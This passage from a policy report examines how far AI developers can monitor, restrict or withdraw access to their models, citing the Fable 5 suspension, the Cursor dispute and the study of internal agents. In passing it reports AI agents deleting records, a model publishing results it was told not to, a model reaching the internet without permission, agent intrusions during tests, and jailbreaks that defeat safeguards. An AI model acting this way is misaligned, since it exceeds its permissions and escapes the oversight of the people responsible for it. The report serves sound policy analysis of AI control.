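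If the same deletion had happened in 2026, the firm would have had none of the high-risk duties. The same would be true in 2028 if the agent had only sorted the client's invoices. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would still apply if the records contained personal data. It treats the accidental loss of such data as a breach, so the firm would normally have to tell the client promptly. The AI Act gives individuals and companies no right to sue, so the client would have to seek compensation under its contract or other laws.

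### Rules outside the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulate the developers of the most capable models. Their main duties depend on who the developer is rather than how a customer uses the system, which avoids arguments over whether an agent is high-risk. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the two laws cover only large developers and could miss a very capable agent from a small company.

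Both laws mainly require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Neither appears to require them to monitor customers' agents, although developers that don't will find fewer incidents to report. The deletion of the applicant records would be far too minor for either law to apply.

According to Wang, Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) tells organisations that deploy agents to keep people accountable for them, build human control into every stage of their use, and divide responsibilities clearly with outside suppliers. The recruitment firm, for example, could have agreed in advance which logs the router and the cloud company would keep. But the framework is a practical guide for enterprises, and it leaves most of the work to the deployer.

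The EU comes closest to requiring companies to study how customers use their products. Providers of high-risk systems will have to collect and review information about how those systems are used, and the Code already calls for developers of the most capable models to gather information after release. Neither rule clearly requires a host to check each customer's requests. A host that does so is mostly enforcing its own terms, and could reduce those checks without clearly breaking any of these laws.

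## What can a developer still stop, and is that power likely to last?

No law clearly requires a developer to check each customer's requests, and when customers use its model through some other companies' services, the developer doesn't receive their requests. It can still decide whether customers have access to the model at all. For example, Anthropic can't read what customers send to Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but when it withdrew two models in June 2026, Bedrock customers lost access to them too.

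A developer may still be able to cut off access to its model even when it can no longer see how customers use it. But it may then have to cut off legitimate customers along with those misusing the model.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. The company thought the flaw too minor to justify a recall, but it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans.

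NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) says the suspension covered Anthropic's own apps, its API and partner platforms such as Bedrock. The government's information about the jailbreak came from a trusted partner that CNN identified as Amazon, which runs Bedrock.

Anthropic says it had to cut everyone off to be sure of complying. An identity check covers only the account's owner, and an API account doesn't normally show its users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concludes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that AI companies and their customers now need to consider whether to check users' nationality.

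Nobody has published the number of lawful users who lost access. Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that probably means everyone who could have used it, since few models gain that many active users in three days. Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which the order didn't affect.

The government let selected US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Neither side explained what had changed technically.

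The episode is strong evidence that a withdrawal can be quick and can cover routes the developer doesn't monitor, but much weaker evidence that withdrawing one model prevents harm. Anthropic says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if it was right, anyone looking for those flaws could have used another model.

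The order also shows that the developer doesn't always make the decision. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the US government can now cut off users in allied countries from a leading model overnight.

### Restricting the strongest hacking skills

A developer can avoid some recalls by restricting access to the most dangerous abilities from the start. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, according to the investor Tunguz. Fable is open to ordinary customers, but Anthropic passes certain questions about hacking and biology to Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI has a similar scheme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber. In June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, but it objected that such oversight "should not become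 the long-term default".

Vetting customers in advance helps where a filter can't tell an attack from an authorised test, because an approved security company is more likely to have permission from the system's owner. But vetting doesn't protect against someone who steals an approved company's API key, and it shuts out honest people who haven't been vetted. Anthropic acknowledges that many users find Fable's safeguards too broad.

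RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to give different customers different levels of access, but it objects that developers set the levels case by case, without shared standards or a clear way for rejected applicants to appeal. Some security researchers who do have access don't fully understand what kind of access they have, which makes it harder for them to test the model properly.

### The Cursor deadline

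OpenAI tried to use the same power against an intermediary, Cursor, a code editor that offers agents built on several developers' models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, the latest date its contract allowed.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of misuse, so it based its decision on the new owner's record, not on Cursor's requests.

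OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access and, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, set no new deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the deal adds OpenAI's Astra models and strengthens protections around how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs.

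The companies haven't published those protections, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gained real control or mainly kept a customer. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's unconfirmed guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing.

Even if OpenAI had ended Cursor's access to its models, most of Cursor's users would have noticed little. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of user traffic. That figure is a share of traffic rather than of users, and Truell had reason to make the loss sound small.

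Users could also have connected their own OpenAI keys. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that these keys would have worked for chat and ordinary agent requests, but not for automations or for agents running in the background or the cloud. The cutoff would therefore have stopped Cursor's least supervised uses of OpenAI's models but allowed many others to continue. It might even have helped OpenAI monitor the remaining uses more closely, because each programmer would have had a separate account instead of sharing Cursor's.

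The market research company IDC (2026) argued in September that the decision turned access into "a competitive instrument", because OpenAI sells a rival coding agent, Codex. The reversal makes that motive look less important, but doesn't rule it out. The threat of a cutoff may also have helped OpenAI get better terms.

### What a withdrawal leaves behind

Withdrawing access stops further requests, but it doesn't reverse what an agent has already done. For example, when Anthropic banned the spies who had used Claude in 2025, the ban didn't recover the data they had stolen.

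It also doesn't stop a script that runs without the model, such as the one that deleted the signed contracts every night, though it does stop any script that sends requests to the model. OpenAI will retire GPT-5 and o3 from its API on 11 December 2026, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that any program still requesting them will then get an error. Versions of these models that customers have retrained will stop working on the same day.

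OpenAI gave six months' notice of that shutdown, so customers have had time to check their scripts. A sudden withdrawal can cause damage of its own. For instance, an agent moving a company's records from one server to another might stop with half the records in each place.

The agent might also keep running on another developer's model, because a gateway that switches models when one fails would also switch when a developer withdraws access. The deployer may not notice the change, and the new developer may never learn why the previous one withdrew access.

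A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Some developers of open-weight models try to keep a little control through their licences. Tunguz reports that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, requires hosting companies with more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months to pass a security review before they offer the model commercially. A large cloud company would probably obey because Z.ai could sue it, but a criminal running the model on a private computer wouldn't be worried about a lawsuit.

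Stolen weights would be just as hard to recall. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make theft harder. A developer's power to withdraw a hosted model depends on precautions like this, because a single theft of the model's weights could end that power.

If Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse a request or to stay within its instructions, that training still works when people reach Claude through Bedrock, a relay or a stolen key, even if nobody at Anthropic can see the request. Claude can still prevent the deletion of a database, for example, by declining to carry it out.

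But training isn't reliable enough to replace the other controls. The OpenAI model that published its results on GitHub had been told not to, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that broadly defeats a model's safeguards.

Improving a model's training also takes longer than banning an account, and a new version doesn't immediately replace the old one everywhere. For example, Amazon and Google set their own schedules for retiring Claude models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026).

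### Why the power might last

The strongest models are expensive to run, which is one reason to expect most of their use to stay on large servers. Clubic repeats a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. That sum may include training, so it can't be read as the cost of answering requests alone, but it suggests that few companies could compete at that scale. Cost is a weaker reason to expect the developer to keep control, because a company with an open-weight model can rent servers from someone else.

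Developers also have a commercial reason to host their models, because they can charge for every request and keep the weights from rivals. The same interest makes them reluctant to refuse large customers. The withdrawal of Fable was expensive for Anthropic, and OpenAI gave up its plan to leave Cursor. Developers will probably keep the power to withdraw access but seldom use it against companies that pay them a lot.

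Tunguz thinks control is tightening and writes that "access, not price, is the new scarcity at the frontier". Project Glasswing and Z.ai's licence support this view. Tunguz also cites the Cursor cutoff, but OpenAI reversed it.

Imposing restrictions may also make them less effective over time. RUSI warns that they could push other countries towards open-weight models, over which American developers and the US government have much less control.

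A developer would have more power to see and stop use of its models if agents ran entirely on its servers, but customers still run the vast majority of the tools that Claude uses. IDC expects models and harnesses to become more tightly integrated. That would help developers if customers choose the developers' harnesses, but it also gives SpaceX a reason to combine its Grok models with the editor it bought.

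### Why it might matter less

Control of the API was meant to control outside customers, but developers increasingly use their strongest models themselves. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write "most of the code at major AI companies", and OpenAI's researchers are heavy users of agents. A developer can stop its own agents whenever it likes, but it doesn't need any other company's agreement to run them.

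Developers have begun to limit this use. Sensemaker's *Where the control surface moved* reports that Google DeepMind treats its internal agents as potential insider threats. The company has studied a million records of coding agents at work to improve its monitoring.

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model that advances the state of the art for research meant to make later models more capable. As described, the rule wouldn't have prevented the three intrusions by Anthropic's agents, because they happened during safety tests. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Delaying training is the surest way to stop a model from doing harm, but it works only while the delay lasts.

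Amodei wants US law to require companies to assess a model's risks before using it internally, and to give independent assessors the same access as employees. This would fill a gap, because a company racing its rivals has a strong reason to keep its own agents running. OpenAI says its pause in September, after an internal model got onto the internet without permission, put it at a competitive disadvantage. The June order named Anthropic's foreign employees, which suggests that a government can restrict internal use.

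With private inference, the developer could still close an account, but it would have less evidence for that decision and might act too late or ban the wrong customer.

Capable open-weight models are a more serious threat to this power. If they stay six or seven months behind closed models in hacking, restricting a new model can still help by giving defenders about that long to fix the weaknesses it can find before anyone can download a similar one. This estimate is inferred from past gaps, and the next gap could be longer or shorter.

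The longer an agent works unsupervised, the less a developer can prevent by withdrawing access, because more has happened by the time anyone decides to act. Sensemaker summarises an Anthropic study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. People therefore still directed most of this work, but the study excluded agents that run with nobody present.

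OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a model built to follow instructions could become hard to control if people can no longer understand its decisions and actions. A developer could still switch such a model off, but might not know when that was necessary.

### What would change the forecast

Developers will probably keep the power to refuse access to their strongest models, because they have good commercial reasons to keep hosting them. The usefulness of that power is less certain, because it depends on whether developers notice harm early and how soon people can download a similar model.

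| Trend | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest models stay expensive to run | Users of the best open-weight models still have to rent large servers | A model close to the best hosted ones runs well on an office computer |
| Commercial interest keeps models hosted | Developers sell their best models only as a service | A leading developer sells customers copies of its best model |
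| Developers tighten release | New hacking skills stay limited to vetted customers until defenders have had time to prepare | Developers open the same skills to everyone within weeks to win business |
| Agents move to developers' servers | Developers run a growing share of their agents' tools | Customers still run most of the tools |
| Internal use escapes outside control | Outsiders keep learning of internal incidents only after the damage | Independent assessors can inspect internal agents and have them stopped |
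| Private inference weakens oversight | Developers sell it without a filter that can block requests | Filters inside the protected area block misuse, and developers can update them |
| Open-weight models catch up | The gap in long hacking tasks shrinks to a few weeks | The gap grows, or leading developers stop publishing weights |
| Unsupervised work outpaces the response | Agents work for longer between instructions, while developers still take days to notice harm | Developers reliably stop harmful work within minutes, even in day-long jobs |

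Outsiders can already check some of these, such as the price of servers and the open-weight gap. Internal use is the hardest to track, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and chooses what to publish.
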